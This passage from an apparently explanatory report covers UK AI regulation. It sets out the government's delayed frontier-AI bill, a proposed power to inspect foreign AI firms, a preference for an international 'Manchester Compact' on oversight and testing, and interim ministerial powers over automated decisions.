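In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a bill. Such a bill might have done little for the people in these cases because, according to evidence given to the committee in October 2025, ministers said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament).

In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was examining whether existing institutions and rules needed to change, and was considering "the full range of potential interventions". In October the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Burnham has acknowledged that the Bill doesn't fully deal with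 the wider problems of AI.

The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late, and stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) was posted on 1 December but complains that no reply had appeared, so its signatories probably wrote it earlier.

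On 30 November Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. It would cover human oversight, incident reporting and independent testing, with a particular focus on advanced systems that help build their successors. There is still no timetable for a domestic AI bill.

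Ministers could make some changes sooner. The 2025 Act lets them use regulations to define meaningful human involvement and add to the safeguards for automated decisions, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could also insist, without a new law, that departments publish a transparency record before extending an AI tool nationwide.
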